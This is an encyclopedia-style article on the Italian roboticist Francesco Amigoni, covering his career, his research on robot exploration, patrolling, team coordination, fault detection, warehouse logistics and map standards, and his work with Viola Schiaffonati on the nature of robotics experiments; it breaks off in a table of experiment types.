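# Francesco Amigoni: career, robotics research, and views on experiments and ethics

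## Education, academic posts and professional service

Francesco Amigoni is an Italian computer engineer and a full professor at the Politecnico di Milano. He works on autonomous robots and multiagent systems in the Department of Electronics, Information and Bioengineering and belongs to its Artificial Intelligence and Robotics Laboratory (AIRLab). Since the late 1990s he has also published on philosophical questions about AI and robots, mostly with the philosopher Viola Schiaffonati.

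An autonomous robot senses its surroundings, decides what to do and acts without continuous human control. A vacuum cleaner that maps a flat and plans its own route is a simple example, unlike a factory arm that repeats one fixed motion. A multiagent system is a set of programs or robots, called agents, that each make decisions and interact, whether by sharing a task, bargaining or competing. A group of robots searching a building together is a multiagent system made up of autonomous robots, and much of Amigoni's research concerns such groups.

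Amigoni's own *Curriculum Vitae*, which ends in August 2023, is the fullest record of his career. He took the Laurea, then the long first degree at Italian universities, in computer engineering at the Politecnico di Milano in 1996, and a doctorate there in 2000. He was a visiting scholar at Stanford University's Robotics Laboratory from December 1999 to September 2000, on one of ten Fulbright grants for study in the United States. Back in Milan, he worked until 2001 as a research assistant in a programme on databases and information systems. According to the Politecnico, he became an assistant professor in February 2002, an associate professor in May 2007 and a full professor in April 2021. All three posts were in the same department, which was called the Dipartimento di Elettronica e Informazione when he arrived as a doctoral student and later added bioengineering to its name. Accounts of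 his career use both names.

### Dynamic agency and Marco Somalvico

Amigoni's doctoral thesis, *Dynamic Agency: a Methodology and Architecture for Multiagent Systems*, deals with a practical difficulty in programming cooperative systems. Each agent has to perform its own specialty, such as driving a wheeled base or reading a sensor, and also work with the others. The specialties differ, but the cooperation has to run the same way in every agent. A programmer who writes both into a single block of code has to redo the cooperative part for each new robot.

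On his research page, Amigoni describes each agent in the thesis as a pair of "semiagents": an operative one, which offers the specialised functions, and a cooperative one, which ties the agent into a common framework. The designer first chooses the operative semiagents that best suit the task, a step called "recruitment". A mobile program, which can travel between computers and run on each, then visits every operative semiagent and leaves a copy of itself there to serve as that agent's cooperative half. Because all the copies come from the same program, the agents cooperate in a uniform way from the start, and the designer can change the team or reuse its parts without rewriting them. The word "agency" refers to the system as a whole.

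Amigoni began developing the idea before his doctorate, in a 1996 Laurea thesis on the notion of agency in AI that he wrote with D. Zanisi. He continued working on it well after the doctorate, collecting the main results for robots in a 2008 journal article and publishing a further study of the recruitment problem in 2013. He now lists the topic among his past interests.

Amigoni did his early work with Marco Somalvico, who co-wrote his first seven journal articles, published between 1999 and 2003. Somalvico was one of the pioneers of AI in Italy. According to the Politecnico di Milano's memorial page *SOMALVICO MARCO*, he spent three years at Stanford, where he worked with John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, and became full professor of AI in Milan in 1980. He brought IJCAI, the field's main international conference, to Milan in 1987 and helped found the Italian Association for Artificial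 Intelligence the next year. He also believed that engineering and the human sciences needed each other, and late in life he grew very fond of philosophy. Some of this shows in his articles with Amigoni and Schiaffonati, which discuss creativity, scientific discovery and the relation between people and intelligent machines.

Somalvico died suddenly in November 2002. He and Amigoni were scheduled to teach a master's course together that academic year, in a programme with the University of Illinois in Chicago. Amigoni taught it alone the next year. In 2005 the Italian association gave Amigoni its award for young researchers, named after Somalvico, and in 2012 Amigoni and Schiaffonati edited a book about Somalvico.

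### AIRLab, teaching and doctoral students

Somalvico also founded AIRLab, in 1973 according to the Politecnico di Milano's *AIRLab* page and in 1971 according to an older AIRLab home page. In Frontiere's interview *Pioneers in artificial intelligence and robotics for 50 years*, Andrea Bonarini, a professor at the laboratory, settled on 1973 but said that dates are hard to establish now that Somalvico has died. The laboratory works on robotics, machine perception, AI and machine learning, and keeps more than 40 robots at two sites in Milan.

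AIRLab's page *Amigoni, Francesco* (2019) lists him under four research lines: artificial intelligence, autonomous robotics, multiagent systems and game theory, and robot benchmarking, which is the design of fixed tasks and scoring rules for comparing robots. It does not list him under philosophy of AI and robotics, a separate line on AIRLab's *People* page, although the university includes the philosophical aspects of AI among his main interests. The laboratory still lists him as an associate professor, a rank he left in April 2021.

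Amigoni taught autonomous agents and multiagent systems to graduate students from 2004 to 2021, and artificial intelligence for nearly as long. In 2021 he moved to two successor courses, Multiagent Systems and Foundations of Artificial Intelligence, which he was still teaching in August 2023. He was technical supervisor for the Italian translation of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the standard textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig (the first volume of the third edition in 2010, and both volumes of the fourth between 2020 and 2022). From 2001 to 2007 he was a scientific collaborator on three magazine series about robots for the publisher De Agostini, including one for readers who wanted to build their own.

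Amigoni names eight doctoral students in the CV, with the posts that most of them held in August 2023:

| Student | Doctoral years | Subject of the thesis | Post in August 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nicola Gatti | 2002–2005 | Multiagent models of physiological phenomena | Full professor, Politecnico di Milano |
| Nicola Basilico | 2008–2011 | Exploration and patrolling by mobile robots | Associate professor, Università degli Studi di Milano |
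| Alberto Quattrini Li | 2012–2015 | Exploration strategies and their evaluation | Tenure-track assistant professor, Dartmouth College |
| Matteo Luperto | 2013–2016 | Models of the structure of whole buildings | Temporary researcher, Università degli Studi di Milano |
| Jacopo Banfi | 2014–2017 | Exploration by robot teams with restricted communication | Robotics engineer, Dexterity Inc. |
| Alessandro Riva | 2015–2018 | Information gathering by mobile robots | Not given |
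| Davide Azzalini | 2018–2022 | Detection of anomalies in robot behaviour | Postdoctoral researcher, Politecnico di Milano |
| Benedetta Flammini | From 2021 | Not given | Doctoral student |

Several of them, especially Basilico and Luperto, remained Amigoni's co-authors for years. Flammini and Amigoni were still publishing together in 2025. Politecnico di Milano's publication record, *AMIGONI, FRANCESCO*, lists a paper by them from that year on agents that pick up and deliver goods while outsiders move through the same space.

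Amigoni coordinated the department's share of two European Space Agency projects on multiagent software, from 2007 to 2009 and from 2011 to 2015. Industry funding has become more important recently. The electrical equipment maker ABB funded doctoral grants and a series of small projects on data from medium-voltage switches, and Huawei funded a project on distributed intelligence from 2021 to 2023.

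### Journals, conferences and committees

Most of Amigoni's professional service has been in peer review. In 2019 he took on editorial roles at three robotics journals, and in 2020 he became an associate editor of a fourth, *IEEE Transactions on Robotics*, a leading journal in the field. (IEEE is the international engineers' association that also runs the standards work described below.) In August 2023 he listed all four roles as continuing.

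His conference roles have often combined robotics and multiagent research. He co-chaired the robotics track of AAMAS, the main conference on autonomous agents and multiagent systems, in 2016, its robotics area in 2022 and its workshops in 2023. In 2023 he was also an area chair at IJCAI and at its European counterpart, ECAI. Between 2016 and 2023 he helped organise a yearly workshop on autonomous robots and multirobot systems, nearly always at AAMAS. He joined the IEEE Robotics and Automation Society's technical committee on multirobot systems in 2014. He has reviewed grant proposals for the European Research Council and for funders in Canada, Israel, the Netherlands and Romania. In 2010 and 2011 he reviewed applications for the Fulbright programme, which had earlier sent him to Stanford.

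Amigoni is listed as an associate editor in the IEEE Robotics and Automation Society's *ICRA 2026 Associate Editors* (2026), for the society's large annual robotics conference. According to the list, 2026 is the first year of a new period in the role; he had served for three earlier periods between 2008 and 2017. He is also on IFAAMAS's *AAMAS 2026 Senior Program Committee*, a role he has held in most years since 2018.

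### The RoboCup Rescue competition

In June 2012, Amigoni led PoAReT, the Politecnico di Milano Autonomous Robotic Rescue Team, to victory in Mexico City in the virtual robot competition of the RoboCup Rescue Simulation League. RoboCup is a family of international robot contests, best known for football. In the virtual robot competition, each team writes the software for a group of simulated robots that search a devastated area for victims and build up a picture of it for the rescuers. Politecnico di Milano's *RoboCup Rescue Simulation League, Virtual Robot Competition* lists the other members of PoAReT, all master's students: Alain Caltieri, Riccardo Cipolleschi, Giovanni Conconi, Michele Giusto, Matteo Luperto and Mladen Mazuran.

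*RoboCup 2012 Rescue Simulation League Winners* (Amigoni, Visser and Tsushima, 2013) describes how the system worked. The robots, mostly wheeled, carried laser range finders, sonar and a camera. From the laser readings they drew a map of line segments, which marked walls, obstacles and frontiers, the borders between areas already seen and areas still unknown. They divided the frontiers among themselves by auction, then drove to them and extended the map. The software also labelled rooms and corridors and identified doorways, so that a robot could get through narrow doors by approaching them head-on. When the image software found a likely victim, it alerted the one human operator, who could steer the team with broad commands or take over a single robot.

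Over the first three days, PoAReT found 11 victims in 41 minutes, while the next two teams took 57 and 59 minutes to find the same number. Amigoni and colleagues credit the robots' high degree of autonomy. That is plausible, but the contest compared whole systems, including their operators, so it could not isolate one cause. The field was also small, with 15 teams from eight countries across the league's three competitions. On the third day, the line-segment maps did not work well in an irregular building with several levels.

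Amigoni sat on the competition's technical committee from 2013 to 2017. In 2016 he, Arnoud Visser and M. Shimizu held a workshop in Leiden on the future of robot rescue simulation, as part of an effort to draw more teams into the league.

### Standards for robot maps

In a 2014 workshop paper, *IEEE Standard for Robot Map Data Representation for Navigation*, Yu and Amigoni argued that a common map format would make it cheaper to exchange maps and easier to compare robots, especially in places such as factories where machines from many vendors work side by side. Without a common format, each maker stores navigation maps in its own way, so one company's robot cannot use a map made by another's.

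The format became the standard IEEE 1873-2015. It covers two-dimensional maps, both metric maps, which record where things are and how far apart, and topological maps, which record places and the connections between them. The basic unit is a "local map" with an identifier, a position offset, a type and a coordinate system. Rules for converting coordinates let a robot relate one local map to another. The format can also record uncertainty about position, which Yu and Amigoni found missing from comparable standards by other bodies. Robots can exchange maps made by any method as files in XML, a common text format for structured data.

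The working group started in 2011 under Wonpil Yu, of a South Korean research institute, and met twice a year at the big robotics conferences. Amigoni was a member until 2013 and vice-chair until 2015. IEEE (2015) approved the standard that September and published it in October. Amigoni was then first author, with Yu and colleagues, of *A Standard for Map Data Representation* (2018), which presented the standard to roboticists. On 26 March 2026 IEEE moved it to "inactive-reserved" status, an administrative step for standards that have gone ten years without a revision.

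By then IEEE had also published a three-dimensional counterpart, IEEE 2751-2025. Amigoni has chaired its working group since 2016. IEEE authorised the project in February 2017 and published the 68-page standard on 2 January 2026 (IEEE, 2026). It covers common ways of describing a space in three dimensions, including point clouds (sets of measured points) and polygonal meshes (surfaces made of small flat pieces), and it replaces XML with JSON, a lighter text format. According to the IEEE Robotics and Automation Society's *IEEE P2751 Standard for 3D Map Data Representation for Robotics and Automation*, it is intended for robots on the ground, in the air, in space, underwater and underground, and for handling objects as well as navigation. Manufacturers can keep their own formats inside the robot and convert maps only when exchanging them. The standard covers only static maps, so two robots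 can use it to share the shape of a warehouse but not the movements of the people and forklifts inside.

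## Algorithms for robots that explore, patrol and work in teams

### Where to look next

A robot in an unfamiliar building has to make its own map. How long that takes depends largely on its exploration strategy, the rule it uses to choose where to go next. With most strategies, the robot scans its surroundings, adds the scan to its map, lists reachable positions along the frontiers between mapped and unmapped space, scores them, drives to the best one and scans again. Roboticists call this approach "greedy" because the robot plans only one move ahead. It knows too little about the rest of the building for long plans to be useful.

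Exploration strategies differ mainly in how they score candidate positions. The simplest rule sends the robot to the nearest frontier, even if only a corner remains unseen there. A rule that considers only new information can send the robot from one end of the building to the other and back. Many strategies therefore combine distance and new information. In 2002, for example, González-Baños and Latombe published the score A·e^(−λL), where A is the unexplored area visible from a position, L is the length of the path to it and λ sets the weight of distance. The formula worked well in tests, but no theory explained why the penalty for distance should be exponential or what value λ should take.

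Amigoni, Caglioti and Galtarossa, in *A Mobile Robot Mapping System with an Information-Based Exploration Strategy* (2004), looked for a firmer basis in relative entropy, a measure of uncertainty from information theory. Amigoni and Caglioti (2010), in *An Information-Based Exploration Strategy for Environment Mapping with Mobile Robots*, later presented the theory and the working system in a journal article. Their map is a set of points on walls and obstacles, each with a margin of error. The score of a position has four parts, and the robot goes where the total is lowest:

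- Error in the robot's own position raises the score, because it blurs every point in the next scan.
- Points that the robot would see for the first time lower it.
- Points that the robot would see again also lower it, because a second measurement sharpens them and helps the robot work out where it is.
- The distance to the position raises it.

New points count for much more than old ones. A new point lowers the score in proportion to ln(P/σ), where P is the expected total length of the outlines on the map and σ is the sensor's error. For an old point the term is ln(σp/σ), where σp is the point's earlier error. With the 2004 settings (P = 20, σ = 0.0001 and σp twice σ), the two terms are about 12.2 and 0.7, so one new point is worth nearly 18 old ones. Still, few earlier strategies gave any credit for old points.

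The rule worked as intended on a wheeled robot with a laser scanner. The robot chose the nearer of two positions expected to yield equal information, and when distances were equal, it chose the position expected to yield more. Amigoni and colleagues also showed a case where planning only one move ahead fails because the robot takes the best immediate position and misses one that would let it see a large unexplored area.

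In *Experimental Evaluation of Some Exploration Strategies for Mobile Robots* (2008), Amigoni ran 600 simulated trials to compare the rule with three alternatives: González-Baños and Latombe's formula, a rule that counts only new information, and random choice among frontier positions. The table gives the average distance the robot travelled to cover 95% of each environment with a sensor range of 15 metres.

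| Environment | Random | New information only | González-Baños and Latombe | Relative entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 3,473 | 2,390 | 1,121 | 1,132 |
| Large open space | 11,750 | 4,842 | 4,768 | 4,313 |
| Large space with obstacles | 2,880 | 1,027 | 767 | 778 |

Taking distance into account halved the journey in the office, but in the open space only the random rule differed significantly from the rest in statistical tests. The entropy score and the older formula performed alike in the space with obstacles too. The rule derived from theory was about as good as the improvised one, and Amigoni left open which kind of definition is preferable.

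### Combining several criteria

Besides distance and new area, a rescue robot must account for whether it will have a radio link to report victims and whether its battery will last. The Amsterdam and Oxford team in the RoboCup Rescue competition, which Amigoni's team PoAReT won in 2012, scored a frontier by multiplying the free area beyond it by the probability of radio contact and dividing by the distance. That formula handles only those three criteria, so adding battery charge requires a new formula.

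Basilico and Amigoni (2011), in *Exploration strategies based on Multi-Criteria Decision Making*, used a method that works for any number of criteria. It starts by putting every criterion on a scale from 0 to 1. The designer then gives a weight to each criterion and also to each group of criteria, and a formula called the Choquet integral turns the scores and weights into one number:

C = Σⱼ (u₍ⱼ₎ − u₍ⱼ₋₁₎) · μ(A₍ⱼ₎)

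Here u₍₁₎, u₍₂₎ and so on are the candidate's scores from lowest to highest, with u₍₀₎ = 0. A₍ⱼ₎ is the set of criteria on which the candidate scores at least u₍ⱼ₎, and μ gives the weight of that set. The formula multiplies each increase from one score to the next by the weight of the set of criteria that reach the higher score, then adds up the results.

Suppose two candidate positions score (0.9, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.5) on two criteria. An equally weighted average gives both 0.5. Suppose instead that each criterion alone has weight 0.3 and the two together have weight 1. The first position scores at least 0.1 on both criteria, which contributes 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, and a further 0.8 on only one, which contributes 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24, for a total of 0.34. The second position ranks higher because it scores 0.5 on both criteria, for a total of 0.5 × 1 = 0.5.

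The pair in this example has more weight than the sum of its members' weights, which Basilico and Amigoni call synergy. The reverse, redundancy, suits criteria that measure nearly the same thing, such as distance and battery use. A longer trip usually uses more energy, so a plain sum would count a long trip twice. If every group's weight equals the sum of its members' weights, the formula becomes an ordinary weighted average.

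For the rescue robots, Basilico and Amigoni gave new area a weight of 0.5, distance 0.3 and radio contact 0.2. They gave area and distance together 0.95, more than their sum of 0.8, and distance and radio contact together 0.4, less than their sum of 0.5. They chose the weights by hand, which becomes laborious as criteria are added, because three criteria need six weights and four need fourteen. They did not claim that any set of weights was the best.

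To test the strategy, they put it into the Amsterdam and Oxford team's software, so that only the scoring rule changed. They compared it with the team's original formula, a simple difference between area and distance, and the nearest-frontier rule. One or two simulated robots explored two buildings, with ten 20-minute runs for each combination. The multi-criteria strategy mapped the largest area in most runs. In the cluttered building with many rooms, its lead over the original formula and the simple difference was not statistically significant. In the building with open spaces, it significantly beat the original formula and the nearest-frontier rule, and its lead over the simple difference was borderline significant.

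Basilico and Amigoni attribute the contrast to the candidate positions available to the robots. In the cluttered building, a single robot had about 30 at each step, all much alike. In the open one, it had about five, and one was often far better than the rest. This explanation fits the data, but ten runs per setting could also have been too few to detect a modest difference.

They also tried a strategy that changed its weights halfway through, favouring new area for the first ten minutes and short trips after that. It gave the best results in the cluttered building, but in the open one it sometimes sent robots a long way to places with little new area, because the estimates of what was there were wrong.

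A comparison made with researchers at the University of Bonn was less favourable to the method. Holz, Basilico and colleagues (2011), in *A comparative evaluation of exploration strategies and heuristics to improve them*, ran each strategy 50 times in each of two simulated indoor environments and measured how far the robot travelled until no frontiers remained. The nearest-frontier rule did slightly better than the multi-criteria strategy, and both beat González-Baños and Latombe's formula. One reason is that the robot scanned continuously as it drove, so it gathered information even on short trips.

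An observation by Holz and colleagues helps reconcile the two results. They found that the multi-criteria strategy mapped most of a building along a short path, then travelled a long way to fill in leftover corners. The extra travel is a drawback when the test requires a complete map, but matters much less when a rescue team has 20 minutes.

Holz and colleagues also found two additions that shortened the robot's journey under all three strategies. One kept the robot in its current room until it had finished there. The other had the robot turn away from a frontier as soon as it had seen what lay beyond, but this reduced map completeness from about 99% to 98% in one building and 96% in the other.

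### Patrolling against an intruder

A patrolling robot already has its map and must keep returning to the places worth protecting, perhaps while an intruder watches. Amigoni, Gatti and A. Ippedico took a game-theoretic approach to this problem in 2008. *A Formal Framework for Mobile Robot Patrolling in Arbitrary Environments with Adversaries* (Basilico, Gatti and Amigoni, 2009) then presents a framework for environments of any shape.

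The model represents a building as a graph of places connected by passages, and some of the places are targets. On each turn the patroller moves to a neighbouring place, while the intruder either waits or enters a target. A break-in takes several turns, and the patroller succeeds if it reaches the target before the break-in is complete. The patroller commits in advance to a strategy, which gives the probability of each next move. The intruder learns these probabilities by observation, then chooses a target and when to enter it.

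An invented example shows why the patroller should be unpredictable. A corridor has a room at each end, one move from its middle, and a break-in takes two moves. If the patroller goes back and forth, the intruder can wait until the patroller is in the middle of the corridor, then enter the room it just left. The patroller needs three moves to get back, so the break-in always succeeds. If the patroller instead tosses a coin in the middle of the corridor to choose its next room, it catches the intruder at least half the time, whenever the intruder enters and even if the intruder knows the odds.

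Earlier security games treated each side's decision as a single choice. *Patrolling security games* (Basilico, Gatti and Amigoni, 2012) models an intruder who can act while the patrol is under way, and shows that the resulting games do not reduce to the earlier kinds. The aim is to compute the patroller's best strategy, assuming the intruder responds to it as well as possible. To keep the computation manageable, researchers usually let the patroller's next move depend only on its current position. The task then becomes a series of quadratic optimisation problems.

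Basilico and colleagues designed their 2012 algorithms for large cases, but with only one patroller and one intruder. Large cases are difficult to solve. Ho and Ouaknine proved in 2015 that patrolling problems of this kind are PSPACE-hard, so no fast method is likely to be exact in every case. The model also assumes that the intruder knows the patroller's strategy, sees where the patroller is and can wait forever without penalty. A different patrol might do better against an intruder who is hurried or badly informed.

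### Teams with limited communication

In the rescue strategy, radio contact was one criterion among several, and a robot could give up contact to explore a large enough new area. Other missions require contact, for example because the people in charge need regular reports. Banfi, Quattrini Li and colleagues studied this case with Amigoni in *Strategies for coordinated multirobot exploration with recurrent connectivity constraints* (2018). "Recurrent" means that the robots may lose contact as they move but must repeatedly regain it. The planner must therefore choose positions that reveal new space and let the robots relay messages.

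That requires some knowledge of where radio works. Measuring a radio link takes two robots in different places at the same time, so the planner has to coordinate their routes. The *BibTeX records* of dblp, a computer science bibliography, include a 2020 article by Quattrini Li, Amigoni and others on how robot teams can build maps of where they can communicate, and a 2019 article by Riva, Rufi, Banfi and Amigoni on the related problem of finding the shortest route for a robot with limited data storage where communication is restricted.

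Planning for teams is hard even with perfect reception. In their survey *Multi-Robot System for Cooperative Exploration in Unknown Environments*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) class the assignment of targets to exploring robots as NP-hard. No known algorithm can find the best assignment in every case without the computing time becoming impractically long as the problem grows. Restricted communication cannot make the general problem easier, because perfect reception is one case of it. In practice, planners settle for a good assignment, and even the best one would soon be out of date because the map keeps changing.

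### Predicting unseen rooms

Every score that includes new area depends on a guess about what lies beyond the frontier. In his 2008 comparison, Amigoni counted all the unmapped area within sensor range of the candidate position. This overstates the gain whenever a wall stands just out of sight, and similar errors misled the robots in the open building described above.

Walls in a building tend to line up, and offices along a corridor tend to be similar. Much of Amigoni's work with Matteo Luperto uses such regularities to predict a building's layout from an incomplete map. In 2019, Luperto, Arcerito and Amigoni predicted the layout of rooms that the robot had seen only in part. In 2021, Luperto, Fochetta and Amigoni applied such predictions to exploration, so that the expected shape of a room could help the robot choose its next position. By 2023, the work extended to rooms behind closed doors,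 in *Mapping beyond what you can see*.

In a related series of papers, the robot starts with some knowledge of the building, such as a floor plan, and the methods allow for the plan being incomplete or wrong. A prediction can also be wrong, so although a robot can safely use one to decide where to look, it still has to check for a wall before driving through the space.

### Detecting anomalies

Robots that work for long periods without supervision also need to detect when something has gone wrong. Because listing every possible fault in advance is impractical, a common approach is to learn what normal operation looks like from recorded data and raise an alarm when new data depart from it.

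Amigoni, Davide Azzalini and colleagues have used two kinds of model to detect faults in robots. Their 2020 conference paper uses hidden Markov models, which describe a system as moving between states that cannot be observed directly, each with its own typical sensor readings. For a delivery robot, the states might correspond to driving, turning and waiting. A sequence of readings that is very improbable under the model suggests a fault. In 2021 Azzalini, Bonali and Amigoni used variational autoencoders, neural networks that compress data and then reconstruct them. A network trained on normal data usually reconstructs unfamiliar data badly, so a large error can serve as a warning. They called the approach "minimally supervised" because it needs little labelled data, which is useful in robotics, where examples of failure are scarce.

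In a 2024 paper listed in the Politecnico di Milano's publication record, Carminati, Azzalini, Vantini and Amigoni move from single robots to swarms and distribute fault detection among the robots.

### Carrying goods among other robots

Amigoni's most recent work on teams concerns multi-agent pickup and delivery, the problem of running a robotic warehouse. Tasks keep arriving, each with a place to collect an item and a place to deliver it. The planner assigns tasks to robots and finds routes that avoid collisions between them. In 2023, Amigoni and colleagues published papers that add complications from real warehouses. One deals with robots that fall behind schedule, and another uses the probability that a task will appear at a given place.

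Also in 2023, Flammini, Azzalini and Amigoni added a second team of robots to the same space. This undermines the basic assumption that one planner controls every robot. Such a planner can reserve each stretch of aisle for one robot at a time, but it cannot do this for robots that belong to someone else.

Robots sharing a warehouse can deadlock, meaning that they block one another and none can move. If two robots meet head-on in a narrow aisle, a planner that controls both can back one out. If one belongs to another company, the planner can move only its own robot, which may be blocked from behind by a third. Flammini, Sipahioglu and Amigoni presented a deadlock-free solution for this case in a 2025 paper, also listed in the Politecnico di Milano record. Avoiding deadlock is a separate goal from speed, because a plan with short average delivery times is of little use if it occasionally halts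 the whole warehouse.

### How exploration research has moved on

When Amigoni began comparing exploration strategies, researchers wrote the scoring rules by hand. Many have since turned to deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns a strategy by trial and error in many simulated runs. In *Explore-Bench* (2022), Xu, Yu and colleagues built a benchmark for both kinds of method. Its simplified simulator generates thousands of training environments and processes a ten-metre corridor in 1.4 seconds, while a real robot takes at least ten. They cite Amigoni's 2008 comparison among earlier evaluations, and object that none of these came with public data sets. They also record the times to reach 90% and 99% coverage separately, which would show the quick early progress and slow finish that Holz and colleagues noticed.

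Other researchers have used general-purpose AI models to choose the robots' destinations. In *COMRES-VLM*, Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2025) give a picture of the shared map, with the frontiers marked, to GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model that accepts images and text. The model returns a list of destinations for each robot. On the largest simulated maps, a team of six robots finished exploring in 323 time steps on average, compared with 360 for the better of two conventional planners.

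The advantage was much larger when the robots had to find an object, at 162 steps against 366. But in that test the model also received a hint in plain language, which the conventional planners could not use, for example that the object was probably in the bottom rooms, deep in the corridor. On medium-sized maps, adding the hint to one version of the system cut the search from 226 steps to 106, so the hint accounts for much of the gain. Being able to use such hints is still valuable, because rescuers often have some idea of where people are likely to be.

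The model was also slow. In a fixed test scenario, it took nearly seven seconds to plan, while one of the conventional planners took a quarter of a second. If a robot reaches its last destination before new instructions arrive, it heads for the nearest frontier, the rule that narrowly won the comparison with Bonn in 2011.

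## Robot experiments and the work with Viola Schiaffonati

Amigoni compared exploration strategies and found that none was best overall, because the ranking changed with the building and the measure of success. Since about 2009, Amigoni has also studied what researchers can conclude from such tests, mainly with Viola Schiaffonati, a philosopher at the same laboratory.

Amigoni and Schiaffonati have worked together since 1998, at first on multiagent systems and scientific discovery. Amigoni's interest in experimental method began with a practical complaint, which he made with Gasparini and Gini in *Good Experimental Methodologies for Robotic Mapping* (2007). They wrote that researchers rarely replicated one another's experiments or used them to compare methods, and that robotics would advance significantly if they could. With Schiaffonati, he took up the broader question of what an experiment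 in robotics is. Their 2017 handbook chapter, *Models and experiments in robotics*, reviews the field's answers, from simulations to competitions.

### What robotics can borrow from natural science

In 2009, Amigoni, Reggiani and Schiaffonati, in *An insightful comparison between experiments in mobile robotics and in science*, examined 17 papers on localization and mapping, including Amigoni's own 2008 comparison of exploration strategies. They judged the papers by principles drawn mainly from physics:

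- **Comparison:** researchers know the earlier results and document their own well enough for others to compare new results with them.
- **Reproducibility and repeatability:** a result is reproducible if other people can obtain it from the same starting conditions with the same kind of instruments and techniques. It is repeatable if it holds over many trials at different times and places, which makes luck an unlikely explanation.
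- **Justification:** the conclusions rest on all the data, and the researchers explain the data as well as collecting them.

Their example of failure is cold fusion. In 1989 the chemists Stanley Pons and Martin Fleischmann announced that they had produced nuclear fusion on a tabletop. They gave too few details for others to reproduce the experiment, and the result turned out not to be repeatable.

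Together, the 17 mapping papers covered all the principles, but almost no single paper did. Most tested a system in only one environment, often a university building. Researchers can easily tune the software to that building and mistake the result for a general one. Amigoni and his co-authors also wanted journals and conferences to accept negative results, which were almost absent from the literature.

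They found two problems that physics does not help with. First, researchers need a correct map, called the ground truth, to check a robot's map. But people want robots to map places for which no correct map exists, so a robot that passes the test may still fail in use. Second, physicists use experiments to test theories, but it is unclear what corresponds to a theory in robotics.

Amigoni and Schiaffonati looked at a larger sample in a survey published in 2014 with M. Verdicchio. It covers 95 papers from the robotics sessions of the AAMAS conference between 2002 and 2012. Every paper from the last three years reported experiments, and researchers increasingly used standard simulators and robots, which makes results easier to reproduce. Other habits had changed less:

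- Simulations outnumbered tests on real robots.
- Sixteen papers linked to additional material, such as data, code or videos, and five of those links no longer worked in April 2012.
- Few papers analysed their results statistically, although the survey gave credit for as little as a standard deviation.
- Only 5 of the 81 papers with experiments reported cases in which the method failed or did badly.

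The survey covers only one conference, and Amigoni and his co-authors warned that 11 years of papers might not be enough to show clear trends. Even so, the papers reported almost no failures, which is striking because robots fail often.

### When a simulation counts as an experiment

Many roboticists test in simulation, so it matters whether such a test counts as an experiment. In *Simulations Used as Experiments in Autonomous Mobile Robotics*, Amigoni, Reggiani and Schiaffonati define a simulation as a model plus its execution. For example, a scale model of a bridge is only a model when it is used to show buyers the final shape, but engineers who expose it to wind and rain to see how the materials hold up are running a simulation.

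A simulation becomes part of an experiment when researchers use it to answer a question, such as how a robot will behave in a real building, and interpret the outcome with that question in mind. A pilot training in a flight simulator is not conducting an experiment, because the pilot is not testing a hypothesis. In his slides *Using Competitions and Simulations for Robotics Experiments*, Amigoni adds that the simulated situations should represent the real ones that matter for the application.

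A robot's contact with the world is harder to model than the robot itself, which people built and should understand. A robot told to move forward 50 centimetres may travel more or less because its wheels slip or the ground is rough. Amigoni therefore gives several grounds for trusting a simulation: the modelling technique has worked before, the results fit accepted data, its predictions come true, and it leads to practical successes.

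A good simulator makes the principles from physics easier to meet. Two teams can use exactly the same building, the ground truth is always available, and nobody has to recharge a battery between runs. Amigoni, Castelli and Luperto, in *Improving Repeatability of Experiments by Automatic Evaluation of SLAM Algorithms*, used simulation to generate large amounts of test data and score mapping software automatically. (SLAM, or simultaneous localization and mapping, means building a map while working out one's own position on it.)

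Public data sets of sensor readings from real buildings fall between simulation and real experiments. They record exactly what the robot sensed, but only along the route it took. A mapping program can process such a recording, but an exploration strategy cannot use it in the same way, because the strategy may send the robot left where the original robot turned right.

### The argument for explorative experiments

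The early papers measured robotics against the standards of natural science. In *Explorative Experiments in Autonomous Robotics* (2016), Amigoni and Schiaffonati argued that some of roboticists' work is a different kind of experiment, which those standards do not fully fit.

In a controlled experiment, the experimenter stands outside the system under test, sets the conditions and varies them one by one. In robotics, the people who test a robot are usually the people who built it. They still need to test it because a robot combines many sensors, motors and programs, and their joint behaviour can surprise even the designers, especially around people. No theory predicts that behaviour well, so designers often cannot state a precise hypothesis or list in advance every factor to hold constant. They learn which factors matter by putting the robot in its environment, watching it and changing the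 design.

Schiaffonati (2022), in *Explorative Experiments*, gives the example of several robots that must search a building for victims after a gas leak. The robots can carry long-range sensors and move slowly, or carry short-range sensors and move fast. According to Schiaffonati, the rescuers have no available method for predicting which version will do better before the robots go in.

Amigoni and Schiaffonati define an explorative experiment as one that investigates what a robot can do, and how it interacts with its environment, without a proper theory to guide the work. They list four features:

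- It tests an artifact, something people built to fulfil a purpose.
- It refines an intervention over repeated rounds and looks for its limits, instead of testing a general theory.
- The designers are often the experimenters.
- The experimenters cannot fully control the conditions from the start, so part of the control comes after the artifact is in its environment.

The first feature introduces a kind of judgement that physics lacks. Schiaffonati points out that a rescue robot can be bad at finding victims, whereas an electron cannot be good or bad at being an electron.

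The definition draws on two ideas from philosophy. Sven Ove Hansson calls an experiment "directly action-guiding" if it is meant to produce a practical result and tests an action that people could later take outside the experiment, as in a painkiller trial. Friedrich Steinle used "exploratory" for experiments, such as those in early electromagnetism, in which researchers look for regularities before a theory exists. Amigoni and Schiaffonati chose the word "explorative" to distinguish their idea from this debate about theory in natural science. They are mainly concerned with the complexity of artifacts and their surroundings.

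### The evidence from prize papers

To show that roboticists already work this way, Amigoni and Schiaffonati examined 11 papers that won prizes for cognitive robotics between 2010 and 2015 at ICRA and IROS, two of the largest robotics conferences. They sorted the experiments using Matti Tedre's five kinds of experiment in computing, but treated trial and field experiments together.

| Kind of experiment | Purpose | Example from the prize papers |
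|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | Show that a system can do the task at all | A robot knowledge format can encode what is needed to pick up and place objects |
| Trial (mostly in a laboratory) and field (in real use) | Measure chosen aspects of a system | Ten trials measure how quickly a robot that helps people carry a table learns a good policy |
| Comparison | Find the best of several solutions | The table-carrying robot works with and without predictions of the person's movements |
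| Controlled | Isolate causes in order to generalize and predict | Hardly any experiment fully qualifies |

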